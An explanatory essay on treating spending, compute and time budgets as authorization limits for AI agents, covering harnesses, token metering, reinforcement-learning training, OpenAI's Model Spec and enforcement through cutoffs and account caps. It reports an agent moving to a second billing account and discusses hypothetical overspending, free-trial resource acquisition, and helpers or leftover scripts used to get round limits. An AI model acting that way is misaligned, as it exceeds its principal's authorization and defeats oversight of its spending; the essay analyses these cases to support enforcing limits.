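# Spending, compute and time budgets as authorization limits for AI agents

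## AI agents, the resources they use and how they are trained

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns by calling tools and running code. This work uses computation, paid requests to other companies' software, rented machines and time. A budget is the amount of one resource that an agent may use in a single attempt at a task or over a period such as a month. People usually set budgets to keep costs down. A budget can also act as an authorization limit, a bound on what the agent is permitted to do, which may be tighter than what it is able to do. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Extra spending sometimes helps to finish a task, which raises the question of whether such training inclines an agent to stay within its budget or to exceed it.

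An agent's principal is the person or organization that it acts for and that can authorize its spending. Suppose the principal is a small firm that wants its incoming emails sorted into complaints and everything else. The firm asks an agent to train a text classifier, a small model that labels text. The classifier must label at least 90 percent of a held-back set of emails correctly. The firm gives the agent the login to its account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers by the hour, and lets it spend $50 there. This example is invented, but training a machine-learning model is one of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a widely used test for coding agents, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

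### The harness and the episode

A language model takes in and produces text, and cannot log in to anything by itself. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, runs its tool calls and can stop it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines the term by four elements, all of which must operate during the task: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the text given to the model; and control mechanisms, including limits. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts budget control among the main aspects of building a harness. Usage varies, and some engineers call the harness itself the "agent". Anthropic points out that a test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. An agent may stay within a $50 limit because of what the model learned in training or because the harness stopped it.

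An episode (or rollout) is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final action or cutoff. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how episodes run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The classifier job would run roughly as follows. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and finally the firm's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, such as a command to list the files, and the harness runs the command and appends the call and its output to the prompt. On the next turn, the model receives the longer prompt and requests some of the emails. It then writes a training script and uses the cloud provider's API (application programming interface, which lets one program make requests of another) to rent a machine with a graphics processor. The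 script runs and the classifier reaches 84 percent accuracy, so the model changes a setting and starts a second run. Once the accuracy passes 90 percent, the model sends the firm an ordinary message instead of a tool call, which ends the loop.

Other harnesses end an episode differently. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. There the agent calls a special function to declare the task complete, and if it never does, the episode stops after 40 turns for the larger of their two models and 50 for the smaller. A turn in this sense is one response from the model together with the execution of whatever it requested. (Bolin uses the word for the whole exchange between a user's message and the agent's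 answer, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.)

### What an agent uses up

Tokens are the resource that a model uses most directly. Software breaks text into these units, each with its own integer code, before the model processes it. The company that runs the model counts the tokens in each request (input) and response (output) and bills for both, normally to the principal. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two common complaints, that users learn the price only when the task is over and that they pay even if the agent fails.

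Input makes up most of the bill because each request includes the whole history of the episode. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth request contains about 50,000 tokens, and the fifty requests together contain 1,275,000, only 50,000 of which are new. Caching reduces this effect by reusing the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt, but Bai and colleagues found that input still dominated the cost with caching switched on. They ran eight models four times each on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults with tests to check the repair. The average problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

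Their figures also suggest that a principal who knows a task well may still have a poor idea of what budget would be reasonable for it. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Higher spending did not reliably improve the result, since accuracy rose a little from the cheapest attempts to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the model more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Human ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted token use.

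A meter measures the use that counts against a budget, and two meters for the same resource can give different totals. Lamb and colleagues count only the tokens that the model generates, including its reasoning, and exclude the task description and the replies from the apps. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict their own resource use, also counts new input. A budget of 3,000 tokens is therefore a tighter limit in *BAGEN* than in Lamb and colleagues' study.

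Environment steps are simpler to count. In the experiments by Lamb and colleagues, every turn counts as one step, however much the agent does in it. An API-call budget in the same experiments counts each call that the agent's code executes, even one that only looks up documentation, but doesn't count thinking or code that makes no calls. An agent that puts five calls into one block of code therefore uses one step instead of five, but still uses five calls. Nobody is billed for steps, which are a rough proxy for tokens and time. Some services charge the account holder for each API request, but the services in AppWorld are simulated and calls to them are free.

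The cloud provider meters rented compute, usually in machine-hours. At $2 an hour, one machine would use up the firm's $50 in 25 hours, and four machines would do so in a little over six. The charge generally continues for as long as the firm has the machine, whether or not a classifier is training on it. A count of tokens or steps reflects very little of this. An agent can rent a machine with a command of a dozen words, and if it finishes its work without releasing the machine, the charges continue after the episode ends.

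Wall-clock time is elapsed time, which a harness can measure with a timer. Codex's tool for running commands, for instance, accepts a time limit in milliseconds for each command. Here too, a step count is a poor substitute, because a ten-hour training run may be a single step. The principal has to wait while the agent works, and also has to pay for any rented machine running during that time.

Most of the other resources can be converted into money: tokens at the model company's price, machine-hours at the cloud provider's rate, and API calls at a fee per call. A dollar budget can therefore cover a mixture of resources, but only if all the charges are counted together. In the classifier example, the $50 limit applies only to the cloud account, and the tokens the agent uses while writing scripts are billed separately. The payer also changes during training, when the developer pays for the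 tokens and the machines, and the "principal" is often no more than a few lines in a prompt. Lamb and colleagues trained agents on budgets of steps, API calls and tokens but left latency and monetary spending to future work, so their results apply to the $50 case only by analogy.

### Internal and external budgets

Lin and colleagues sort these resources by where they are used. An internal budget covers the agent's own computation, mainly its tokens. They cap the total tokens across an episode's turns, and an episode that exceeds the cap is cut short and counts as a failure. An external budget covers what the agent's actions consume in the environment. It usually has several dimensions, each with its own cap, and the agent must stay within all of them.

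One example of an external budget is in a simulation called Warehouse, where the agent manages an electronics distributor's stock. It has limits on dollars spent, weeks elapsed and warehouse space, which is measured in item-weeks (one item stored for one week). The agent faces trade-offs. A larger order may raise sales but also fills the warehouse, and credit that helps with cash this week must be repaid later. The study tested whether agents could forecast how much more of each resource they would need, and the five models in the main tests mostly underestimated it.

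In the classifier example, the agent's reasoning and scripts use the internal budget, while the rented machine uses the external one. The agent can to some extent substitute one for the other. It might reason at length about which settings to try and then pay for a single training run, or reason very little and try twenty settings on rented machines. Capping only tokens would favour the second approach.

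The boundary between internal budgets and external costs is not perfectly sharp. The appendix to *BAGEN* lists tool calls among internal budgets in one place and among the sources of external cost in another. Probably the best reading is that composing a call is internal and whatever the call sets in motion is external. An agent that pays a second language model for answers is an awkward case, because the purchase is an external cost but buys more computation. The distinction is still useful because the two are measured in different places. Every request to the model passes through the harness, which can count the tokens. Machine-hours accumulate at the cloud provider, and the harness has no figure for them unless the provider reports one or somebody has built an estimator.

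### Training on outcomes

A language model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is. The software that runs the model draws tokens according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to quite different episodes. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The developer runs several attempts at one task, a checking program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actions in the better attempts more probable.

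"Better" here means better than the other attempts in the same group. The measure is the advantage, the attempt's score minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

*R*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i* and *G* is the number of attempts. Lamb and colleagues use groups of eight attempts, all with the same task and budget. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate desktop and web software, likewise gives every attempt in a group an equivalent starting state, the same checking program and the same budget. Without this matching, an attempt could score higher just because it had an easier start or a larger budget.

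Suppose an agent in training makes eight attempts at the classifier task. An attempt scores 1 if the classifier reaches 90 percent and 0 if it does not, and two attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.125, and the one failure −0.875. The algorithm then makes the tokens that the model generated in successful attempts somewhat more probable and those in failed attempts somewhat less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The cycle then repeats with new attempts. Lamb and colleagues made 120 such updates to their larger model. A developer can also include a deduction for spending in the score.

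One weakness of the method is that it uses a single number for the whole episode. *T2SPO* (2026) describes a shopping agent that makes a redundant search and then the right purchase. If the outcome is above average, the update reinforces both actions. The same would happen if an agent on the classifier task rented a second machine, never used it and still scored above average. Over many groups, the effect of a useless action should tend to cancel out, since the action will appear in failures about as often as in successes, but a single update can still reinforce it. When the score is pass or fail, the advantage also doesn't distinguish between successes. In the set-up that *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) starts from, every attempt that passes the tests receives the same positive advantage, regardless of the quality of the work.

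If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Developers therefore look for tasks with mixed results. The NorthCUA team ran at least five attempts at each task and kept the tasks whose scores varied. Lamb and colleagues drop any group whose advantages are all zero.

The formula above comes from a variant called Dr. GRPO. The original method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides the advantage by the spread of scores in the group and averages the update over the number of tokens in each attempt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in that averaging. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens receives about the same total penalty as one of 1,000, so the penalty per token is about a tenth as large. Training can therefore push the model towards longer failed attempts, even though the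 score doesn't include length.

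## What makes a budget a limit on authority

In the training example above, the firm's $50 has no effect on the score. Whether an agent trained this way would respect the $50 depends partly on what the firm meant by it. "You have $50" might describe the account balance, the firm's estimate of what a classifier is worth, or a sum the firm hopes will go mostly unspent. The $50 is an authorization limit only if the agent's permission to spend ends there, even when spending more would be worthwhile.

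### Limits, prices, targets and capabilities

Suppose the agent can choose between three classifiers. A small one would cost $12 to train and save the firm $200 of staff time. A medium one would cost $45 and save $260, and a large one would cost $70 and save $400. All three would pass the 90 percent test. The cloud account charges a credit card with a $500 limit.

The card's ceiling is a capability limit, meaning that it limits what the agent can spend, and all of the plans fit within it. If the firm had used a prepaid card with $50 on it, the agent could not have paid for the large plan, so staying within $50 would not be evidence that it respects permissions. A capability limit also blocks only the ways of spending that somebody has thought to block. In July 2026, for example, an agent moved to a second billing account.

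If the $50 is only a guide to price, the agent may spend whatever the result justifies. The small, medium and large plans have net gains of $188, $215 and $330, so it should choose the large one. An efficiency target favours the small plan, the cheapest that passes the test. An authorization limit of $50 excludes the large plan, whatever its net gain, and lets the agent choose between the other two. If the firm wants the most valuable classifier that the limit allows, the agent should choose the medium plan.

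The difference between a price and a limit is easier to see in symbols. Let *V*(*x*) be the value of plan *x*, *c*(*x*) its cost and *B* the budget. Then the two rules are:

$$\text{price: } \max_x \; V(x) - \lambda\, c(x) \qquad\qquad \text{limit: } \max_x \; V(x) \;\text{ subject to }\; c(x) \le B$$

Here λ is the weight given to a dollar of cost relative to a dollar of benefit. Raising λ does not reproduce the limit in this example. The large plan comes out best when λ is below about 3.45 and the small plan when λ is above that, so no value of λ selects the medium plan. A penalty only on spending above $50 would come closer, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. A limit holds however large the benefit is, until someone with the authority to raise it does so.

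### Amount, purpose, period and person

When a firm gives an employee $50 for a train ticket, both understand that the money is for the ticket on this trip and that the manager, not the employee, can increase it. An agent's budget likewise needs to specify an amount, a purpose, a period and a person who may raise it.

Whoever sets a spending limit must decide when money counts as spent. If an agent commits the firm to renting a cloud machine for a month at $200, the provider may have charged only $7 by the end of the first day. The firm still owes the other $193, so a sensible limit counts commitments as well as charges.

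The purpose restricts what the agent may buy. The firm's $50 is for training an email classifier, so the agent may not spend $3 of it on storage for an unrelated project, even if the total stays under $50. The period matters most when a task repeats. If the firm runs the agent three times in a month, a budget of $50 per episode allows $150 in total, but a budget of $50 per month allows only $50.

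An agent can have more trouble than an employee telling who may raise the limit, because the firm's request, the emails, the cloud provider's web pages and the agent's own notes all end up in the same prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks these sources. OpenAI's own rules and messages come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Text that arrives through a tool has no authority unless somebody higher in the ranking delegates it, and the model's own earlier messages have none either.

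If the application's developer has capped spending at $50, the user cannot raise the cap to $80. If the user set the cap, the same user can replace it in a later message. A line in an email such as "the budget is now $500" does not change the cap, and neither does a remark in the agent's notes that $80 should be fine.

### OpenAI's rules on scope and spending

OpenAI's Model Spec (27 October 2025 version) requires an agent with a complex task to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope determines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop to ask. Its examples of side effects include time and money spent.

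OpenAI recommends writing the scope in a semi-structured form so the platform can check, enforce and audit it. Its example is a record called `ScopeOfAutonomy`, with fields for `allowed_tools`, `latest_time`, `max_cost`, `tool_constraints` and free-text `additional_details`. For the classifier, `max_cost` would be $50. The record has no field for who may raise the limit, but under a separate rule, only the original user or developer can approve a change of scope.

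These fields are only suggestions, but every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new scope. OpenAI therefore requires a time limit but not a spending limit. This is probably sensible, since many tasks involve no purchases and an agent can do a lot of damage without buying anything.

OpenAI illustrates the scheme with a business trip. A user asks an assistant to book flights from San Francisco to London, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport through a saved travel account, but does not give a budget. The assistant proposes terms, including a "total budget authority" of $4,000 and completion of all reservations within 24 hours, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The $4,000 limit takes effect only once the user agrees to it.

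The weakness of this arrangement is that a user in a hurry may accept whatever figure appears. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation too often could lead people to approve everything out of habit. An agent that tends to ask for too much could then get a generous limit without breaking any rule. Still, the alternative is for the agent to set the amount itself. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world. It is harder to say what an agent may assume about money when nobody has given it a budget.

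Two rules in the 2025 version deal with acquiring resources. The first prohibits a model from pursuing "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as an end in itself, though the model may consider such things where its instructions strictly require them. The second covers resource acquisition as a means. OpenAI lists it with hacking, deception and the creation of sub-agents as high-risk activities, and prohibits them all unless applicable instructions explicitly authorize them.

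The list includes no definition of resource acquisition. Read literally, the term would cover renting a machine with the firm's $50, but the firm has authorized that. The agent would need separate permission to obtain a machine any other way.

Sub-agents must work under the same scope as the agent that creates them. OpenAI does not say whether they share a single `max_cost`. Presumably they do, since otherwise an agent with a $50 limit could spend $200 by creating four helpers with $50 each.

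Within the scope, the agent should also keep side effects minimal and proportionate to the objective. OpenAI counts direct expenditure as a side effect and adds that even generating tokens may use the user's time and money. Under this scheme, a `max_cost` of $50 is therefore both an authorization limit and a mild efficiency target. The agent must never spend more than $50 and should not approach that amount without a reason.

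### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has since revised the document several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. It reasons in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Giving agents more room for judgment could weaken a spending limit, because an agent might decide that the user would not mind an exception.

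The changes that commentators describe do not go in that direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, so the same people can still raise a limit under the new version. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This seems to forbid an agent from having a helper make a purchase it may not make itself.

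OpenAI kept the principle on side effects but lowered its rank. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new version with that of 18 August 2026. In August the principle was at the "Root" level, which no instruction can override. It is now at the "User" level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for budgets, since a firm could always authorize a larger bill.

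According to 日本時事新聞, the new text also requires an agent to get explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user substantially more than the request naturally implies, and for effects on other people that exceed social norms. A $500 cloud bill for sorting a small firm's emails would presumably require such permission, even if the firm had never mentioned money. Where necessary, the agent should also show the user the trade-offs between cost, speed and quality.

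Both the 2025 and the October 2026 versions require models to treat side effects as real even when a task appears to be a simulation or part of training, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. OpenAI wants models to behave the same way in training and testing as they do in use. An agent that guesses the dollars in its training environment are imaginary should therefore still keep to the limit.

All of these describe intended behaviour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

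### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar part in training the company's Claude models. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and the difference shows in how the two companies treat resources. OpenAI proposes a record of costs and times, while Anthropic sets general standards, asking Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways and not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

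The standard about power matters more for an agent that gathers large amounts of money or compute than for one that spends $55 instead of $50. The standard about high-stakes actions is broader in one way because it covers unstated prohibitions. But most small overspending is not high-stakes, so an agent would have to rely on its general duty to follow instructions.

### Spending caps in a payment standard

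A payment system can turn some of these terms into data that software checks. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for buying from shops through an AI agent. In its specification for delegated payments, the buyer's payment details come with an "allowance" that sets the maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. In the first version, an allowance could cover only a one-time purchase.

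The allowance states the amount and the period explicitly. It uses the merchant and the session as a rough substitute for the purpose, because software can check who is receiving the money more easily than whether the purchase serves the buyer's aim. It has no field for a person who may raise the limit, so a larger purchase requires a new allowance.

The format would not suit the classifier job very well, because a shopping basket has a total at the moment of purchase, but nobody knows the total cost of a rented machine until the agent releases it.

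### Hard cases

Suppose the agent has spent $30 of the $50 the firm authorized, and the classifier labels 91 percent of the held-back emails correctly. Spending the other $20 might raise that to 93 percent. This would stay within the limit, and a firm that receives thousands of emails might well prefer the better classifier. But the firm asked for 90 percent and may have included the extra money only in case training went badly. OpenAI's 2025 rules favour stopping, since they require actions to be narrowly tailored to the objective and to have as few side effects as possible. The agent should deliver the classifier and mention that the remaining $20 might raise its accuracy to 93 percent. If the firm had asked for the best classifier $50 could pay for, the improvement would be part of the objective and the agent should keep training.

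Overspending is most tempting when a small excess would prevent a large loss. Suppose the agent has spent its entire $50 budget and needs $5 more for the last training run. Without a classifier, the firm will have to pay a temporary worker $500 to sort the emails. Almost any owner would agree to the extra $5, and an employee who let the firm lose $500 to save $5 would look foolish. If nobody answers the agent's message in time, obeying the limit leaves the firm $495 worse off.

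But the agent has only its own estimate, and such estimates were mostly too low in Lin and colleagues' tests, so the $5 could easily become $25. A general exception for favourable estimates would also let an agent overspend on very thin evidence, since a $5 payment that might save $500 has a positive expected return whenever the chance of success is above 1 percent. When the first $5 ran out, the agent could apply the same reasoning to the next $5, and the budget would become a cost to weigh against possible savings rather than a limit on spending.

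OpenAI's 2025 wording is that "No exceptions apply", even where going outside the scope seems to be in the user's best interest. The agent should notify the user and ask. The October 2026 version includes a reason, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes: a model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. This is a reasonable default, although it can stall work while the owner is asleep. The firm can reduce such delays by authorizing in advance, say, up to $10 extra to complete a run already under way.

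When an agent can earn money, its budget could limit either its total spending or its spending net of earnings. Suppose the agent has spent its $50, and the cloud provider credits the firm's account with $30 because the agent reported a fault in the provider's software. If the agent spent the $30 on another run, the firm's net outlay would still be $50, which is all it agreed to part with. In some tasks, such as managing a warehouse, reinvesting the proceeds is part of the job.

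A reward the agent earns belongs to the firm, which may have other plans for it. A limit on net spending also allows far more activity than the figure suggests. An agent that spends $50, earns $50 and does this ten times has spent $500 on an authorization of $50. OpenAI's `max_cost` field does not indicate whether the cost is gross or net. But if the firm authorized $50 of purchases, spending the reward widens the scope of that authorization and needs the firm's approval, and setting out to earn money may itself count as unauthorized resource acquisition. By contrast, if the provider refunds a $10 charge for a machine that never started, the agent has recovered part of its original budget.

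Suppose the agent has $4 of its $50 budget left, and a second cloud provider offers new customers a free trial with $300 of computing. Opening an account would keep the firm's costs within the budget. Few principals would expect an agent to ask before using something free, such as an open-source program, but a trial account binds the firm to a contract, may require its card details and may later become a paid subscription. It could also place customers' emails on another company's computers.

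A dollar cap alone would not prevent the agent from opening the trial account, which would give it computing worth six times its budget, none of it supplied by the firm. This is resource acquisition on almost any definition, so OpenAI's 2025 rules require explicit authorization. They also include access among the side effects to be agreed on, and advise limiting it to what the task needs. Anthropic's standards are less decisive here, because opening one trial account hardly counts as seeking power.

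Whether a time budget limits an agent's authority depends on its wording. "Finish by five" sets a deadline for the result, while "stop at five" ends the agent's permission to act. Suppose a firm says "finish by five", and at 4:50 a training run needs another 20 minutes. The agent will be late whatever it does. A classifier at 5:10 may be almost as useful, or useless if the owner needed it for a meeting at five. The deadline alone does not forbid the agent to continue, but the machine is still costing money, so the agent should warn the firm before five and ask whether the run is still worth completing. The name of OpenAI's `latest_time` field could refer to either a deadline or a stopping time. The 24 hours in the London example are a deadline, and the shutdown timer is an instruction to stop.

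If the firm said "stop at five", it may have reasons that the agent cannot see, even if abandoning the run seems to waste everything spent on it and ten more minutes seem harmless. Another job may need the machine, or nobody may be in the office after five to notice a mistake. OpenAI's shutdown timer allows no extension without a new scope, and the October 2026 version has a separate top-level principle requiring models to obey authorized orders to pause or stop. Leaving behind a script that continues training overnight would probably break the new rule against indirect action.

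If the agent stops at five and leaves the rented machine running at $2 an hour, the machine will cost another $32 by nine the next morning. But releasing it at 5:01 would be an action after the limit. OpenAI's 2025 advice is to plan for an abrupt shutdown before taking steps that are hard to reverse. The agent should therefore save its work and release the machine before five, or schedule the release when it first rents the machine.

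## Stated, enforced and implied budgets in training environments

The firm in the classifier example can tell the agent that it has $50 to spend. It can also have the cloud provider refuse charges beyond $50, which limits what the agent can do even if the agent doesn't know about the cutoff. The firm can do either without the other. Developers face the same two choices for every resource when they build a training environment, which is the set of tasks, tools and checking programs in which an agent makes its practice attempts.

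| | A cutoff enforces the budget | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the budget | It can learn to fit its plan to the figure. It never gets past the limit, so it gets no practice at stopping there by itself. | It can learn to stop by itself or to ignore the figure, depending on whether overspending lowers the score. |
| The agent does not see the budget | It can learn a typical pace from attempts that ended too early, but it cannot adjust when the limit changes. | The environment teaches it nothing about the limit. Any budget here is an implied budget, which the agent has to guess. |

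A resource in the bottom right-hand cell has an implied budget only if the principal would expect the agent to respect some limit. Calls to the simulated apps in AppWorld may not have one, for instance, since they are free and a developer may not care how many the agent makes.

A single environment can fall into several cells. When Lamb and colleagues trained an agent on token budgets, the agent saw its token budget and could usually exceed it, had no budget for API calls, and was cut off after 40 or 50 turns. Asking whether an environment has a budget therefore makes little sense without naming the resource.

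### Stating the total and the remainder

Lamb and colleagues put the total budget in the opening prompt and then report both the total and the remainder at every turn. The harness calculates the remainder by subtracting the cost of what the agent has just done:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t), \qquad b_1 = B_0$$

Here *B*₀ is the total budget, *b*ₜ is what remains before turn *t*, *a*ₜ is everything the model writes in that turn, and κ(*a*ₜ) is how much of the budget *a*ₜ uses, measured in the budget's unit (steps, tokens or API calls).

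Suppose the budget is 3,000 tokens and the agent's first three turns use 800, 1,500 and 900. The remainder falls to 2,200, then 700, then −200. In most versions of the experiment, the harness lets the agent continue after overspending, and the effect on its score depends on the reward. One version, Trunc, ends the attempt at the limit, so its budget is enforced as well as stated. Declaring the task complete also counts against the budget, so an agent with one step left can finish within a step budget only by using that step for the declaration.

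Each episode's budget is drawn at random from a fixed set of values, regardless of the task. The same task sometimes allows ten steps and sometimes nearly thirty, so the agent has to read the number in the prompt to know which plan will fit. If hard tasks always came with large budgets, an agent could do well by judging the task's difficulty and ignoring that number.

Some earlier evidence suggests that telling agents how much of their budget remains helps. Lamb and colleagues cite experiments in which giving search agents a larger tool-call budget did not by itself improve the results. Reporting the total and remaining budget helped large models use a larger budget, but only in combination with special strategies for planning and checking, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the reporting. Stating a budget is also not enough to keep models within it, since the untrained models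 in Lamb and colleagues' study saw the same figures and often exceeded their budgets.

Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a test feature of its API, describes a countdown of tokens that only the model can see. The countdown includes tool results as well as what the model writes. In one example, an agent checking code for security problems starts with 100,000 tokens. It writes 5,000 in its first turn, which leaves about 95,000. In the second turn it reads a tool result of 2,800 tokens and writes another 4,000, leaving 88,200. After the third turn it has about 81,000.

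Anthropic describes the budget as a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and says the model may exceed it when stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting cuts off any single response that grows too long, but it doesn't limit the number of responses. In the previous section's terms, the budget is closer to an efficiency target than to an authorization limit. A principal who wants the agent's permission to end at 100,000 tokens would have to say so separately.

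A stated figure can also mislead the agent. Anthropic warns that if a developer's software subtracts past use from the remaining budget while also resending the whole conversation, the countdown drops too fast and the model finishes early. A budget that is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, may lead the model to refuse the task or attempt only a small part of it.

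### Why the agent needs to see the time left

An agent that cannot see how much time remains has trouble learning to act well near the limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) analyses this problem using simulated robots, but the reasoning also applies to language models. Suppose the firm's classifier has reached 88 percent accuracy and another training run would take half an hour. The agent should start the run if it has two hours left, but if it has only ten minutes, it should write to the firm and report its progress.

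An agent that can't see the deadline can't tell these two situations apart, so it will behave the same way in both. Starting the run will sometimes earn a high score and sometimes waste the last ten minutes. Training therefore produces a compromise that depends on how often each situation came up. Adding the remaining time to the agent's observations lets it distinguish the two. In the robot experiments, this significantly improved the results of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm) on tasks with time limits.

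Language-model agents are somewhat better off than the robots because their prompts contain the history of the episode. If every training episode stops at turn 40, a model could learn to wrap up at about turn 35 without being told the limit. But this habit would be wrong as soon as the limit changed, and a history of turns gives little idea of elapsed time unless the tools print the time of day.

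Many cutoffs are not deadlines at all. A trainer who wants a robot to keep hopping forever still has to end each episode somewhere in order to start the next one. This calls for a different calculation. Alongside the agent's behaviour, PPO learns an estimate *V*(*s*) of the total reward still to come from a situation *s*. It improves the estimate by comparing it with a target *y*, and the target for the last step of an episode depends on why the episode ended:

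$$\text{real deadline: } y = r \qquad\qquad \text{convenience cutoff: } y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

*r* is the reward for the last step, *s*′ is the situation in which the episode stopped, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Suppose the trainer stops a simulation at step 200, while a robot is hopping steadily and could have expected another 100 points. The formula for a real deadline sets those points to zero, so training wrongly treats steady hopping as sometimes worth nothing. With γ at 0.99, the other formula counts 99 of the 100 points. At a real deadline, that formula would be wrong because it would count rewards the agent could no longer earn.

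The correction for cutoffs set for convenience is called partial-episode bootstrapping. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated one-legged robot trained with it in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The Dr. GRPO method that Lamb and colleagues use compares each attempt with the group's average and has no estimate *V*, so it cannot estimate the reward an agent would have earned after a cutoff. An attempt that the harness stops at turn 40 gets whatever score the checking program gives to unfinished work, usually zero. If the developer chose 40 only to save machine time, the agent learns from that zero to hurry for a reason that no principal cares about. A developer could leave such attempts out of the update or set the convenience cutoff far above the budget. Lamb and colleagues' largest step budget in training was 29, so outside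 the Trunc version an agent could exceed any of its step budgets well before the cutoff at turn 40 or 50.

### How cutoffs work

A step cutoff is the easiest to build. The harness counts the turns and stops sending requests to the model at the limit. The count is exact, but it doesn't cap spending, because an agent can rent a machine for a month in a single step.

A token cutoff can stop the model in the middle of a sentence or wait until it has finished a response. Waiting lets the model complete the response, but the total can then exceed the limit. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a dollar cap on the tokens an agent uses in one session on Anthropic's platform. The agent was told to write a market report and to keep researching until it was confident that the report was complete. Its prompt did not mention the ten-cent cap. The platform checks the total between requests to the model,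 so it paused the session after the agent had spent twelve cents.

An excess as small as two cents can be large relative to the cap. A blogger who writes as LinuxJedi gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a cap of one cent and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The run ended with a budget error after costing about 8.4 cents. If the budget is checked between requests, the excess is at most roughly the price of one request, so it matters less when the budget covers hundreds of them.

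When a timeout expires, the harness kills the running program, but this doesn't necessarily stop anything the program has started elsewhere, such as a rented machine.

The company that sends the bill enforces the account cap, so the cap can in principle catch spending that the harness doesn't track, including the rented machine.

### Why obedience under a cutoff is weak evidence

Suppose two agents each make 100 attempts at tasks with a limit of ten steps. One has learned to stop by step ten even if its work is unfinished. The other would continue to step 25 in 60 of its attempts if it could. If the environment cuts off every attempt after step ten, both agents stay within budget in all 100 attempts.

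The logs would still provide some evidence, because they would show that the harness had to end 60 of the second agent's attempts. A large number of forced endings suggests that an agent was not going to stop by itself, but a small number is harder to interpret because the tasks may have been short. Lamb and colleagues test natural compliance directly by removing the cutoff and counting how many attempts still end within budget.

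Avilla's demonstration happens to include the other half of such a comparison. When the ten-cent cap stopped the agent, it had made eleven tool calls and written nothing. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed its research, wrote the report and stopped on its own after spending a total of $1.83. The agent did nothing wrong, since the higher cap allowed the spending. But its near-compliance with the original cap did not show that it would spend eighteen times as much if allowed.

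An agent trained under a cutoff may learn to plan its work to fit the limit, because work after the cutoff is never rewarded and finishing in time scores better. But an agent that has learned "nothing after step ten counts" has no reason to stop at step ten when later work does count. It has learned about a limit on what it can do, while the firm's $50 may be only a limit on what it is permitted to do.

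### Account caps in practice

InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's spend caps became generally available in November 2026. A customer sets a monthly amount, and when estimated charges exceed it, Google pauses the service until the next month begins or someone lifts the cap. Each cap applies to one service in one project. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that a cap can cover: the Gemini API, a platform for running agents, and two services for running other people's code.

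The firm's $50 limit would be hard to enforce this way. The list doesn't include ordinary rented machines, and Google warns that caps do not pause continuing charges for existing resources such as computing and storage. A customer can cap the service that runs the agent's model and still be charged for a machine the agent has rented.

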